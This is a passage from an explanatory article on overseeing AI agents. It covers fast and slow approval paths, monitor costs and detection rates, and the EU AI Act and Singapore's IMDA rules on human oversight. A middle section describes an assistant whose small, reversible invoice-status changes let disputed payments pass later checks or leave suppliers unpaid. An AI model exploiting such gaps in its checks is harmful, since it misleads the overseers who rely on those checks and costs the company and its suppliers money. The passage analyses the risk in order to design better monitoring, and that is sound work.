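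The strength of this objection depends on the kind of check. Tallam's component needed only millionths of a second in simulation. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it took a median of 24 thousandths of a second per check. Over 200 steps, that adds about five seconds, while a person spending 33 seconds on each step would add almost two hours. So it's practical for ordinary software to check every step, but not for a person to. Either could be a single point of failure. In Google's sample configuration, a call can't go ahead if the judge is unreachable, which is safe for payments but could stop all work.

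Raj proposes letting most actions, such as searches of approved data and reversible steps, take a fast path, where they go ahead within limits the company set in advance. An action takes a slow path, where it waits for a decision, if it is irreversible or crosses a trust boundary, for example by affecting people outside the company or reading sensitive data. In the Northgate run, the two mailbox searches and two ledger queries would take the fast path, and the payment and the email would take the slow one.

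Auto mode already works roughly like this. Read-only tools run without the judge, and so do edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the judge.

The company still has to choose who decides on the slow path. A gate is enough for an exact rule, and a judge can check the text of an email. People are most useful where the records are incomplete or the decision depends on something the records don't cover. Hossain and colleagues' monitor can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation", and they suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with the missing evidence listed. When they removed part of the monitor's records and had it block every unknown case, only 76.7% of harmless runs finished.

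### Harm made of small, reversible steps

A change made on the fast path can undermine a later check on the slow path. Suppose the assistant may also update the status of invoices in the ledger. Whenever a supplier writes that a dispute is settled, the assistant changes that invoice from "disputed" to "accepted". Each change is internal and easy to reverse, so it takes the fast path. The payments take the slow path, but each one passes the check because its invoice is marked "accepted" and is for less than $1,000. After three months, the company has paid forty invoices that it was still disputing.

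The slow path could have caught this if it had checked who accepted each invoice and on what evidence. That check requires a record of the fast steps. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When they removed its memory of those steps, it detected 16.

Some harmful actions never reach a slow path. If the assistant wrongly marks valid invoices as disputed, no payment goes out to trigger a check, and suppliers go unpaid. Each change can be reversed, but only if someone notices it. Raj relies on continuous observation to detect gradual departures from normal behaviour. The company could also require approval for the next status change after ten in a week. This stateful rule takes almost no resources to run, but someone has to anticipate that status changes could matter.

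Fast and slow paths are therefore a reasonable way to ration review by people and judge models, but the system should still record steps that seem harmless.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

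These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Stand-alone systems count as high-risk if they serve certain purposes, such as recruitment or credit assessment. An agent that screens job applicants would qualify, but an assistant that only pays suppliers probably would not.

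Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that oversight of an agent is effective only if the company records a decision and a reason for every consequential action. The post promotes a tool that does this and acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical design. In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that the company should first have to justify the agent's permissions, and that constant checking could make agents useless.

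The Act's wording doesn't fully support either side. A person can't override a payment that has already gone out, so effective oversight of irreversible actions may in practice require a person to decide beforehand. For reversible actions, being able to monitor and stop the agent could be enough. An organisation whose reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it would struggle to argue that its oversight is effective, however many approvals it has on file.

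The agentic AI framework from Singapore's IMDA is voluntary, but it isn't limited to high-risk uses. IMDA asks organisations to define the points at which an agent needs a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to check that this oversight remains effective over time. This is closer to a slow path than to approving every step. Northgate's $1,000 threshold would be one such approval point, and the company would also have to check whether the head of accounts reads the requests.
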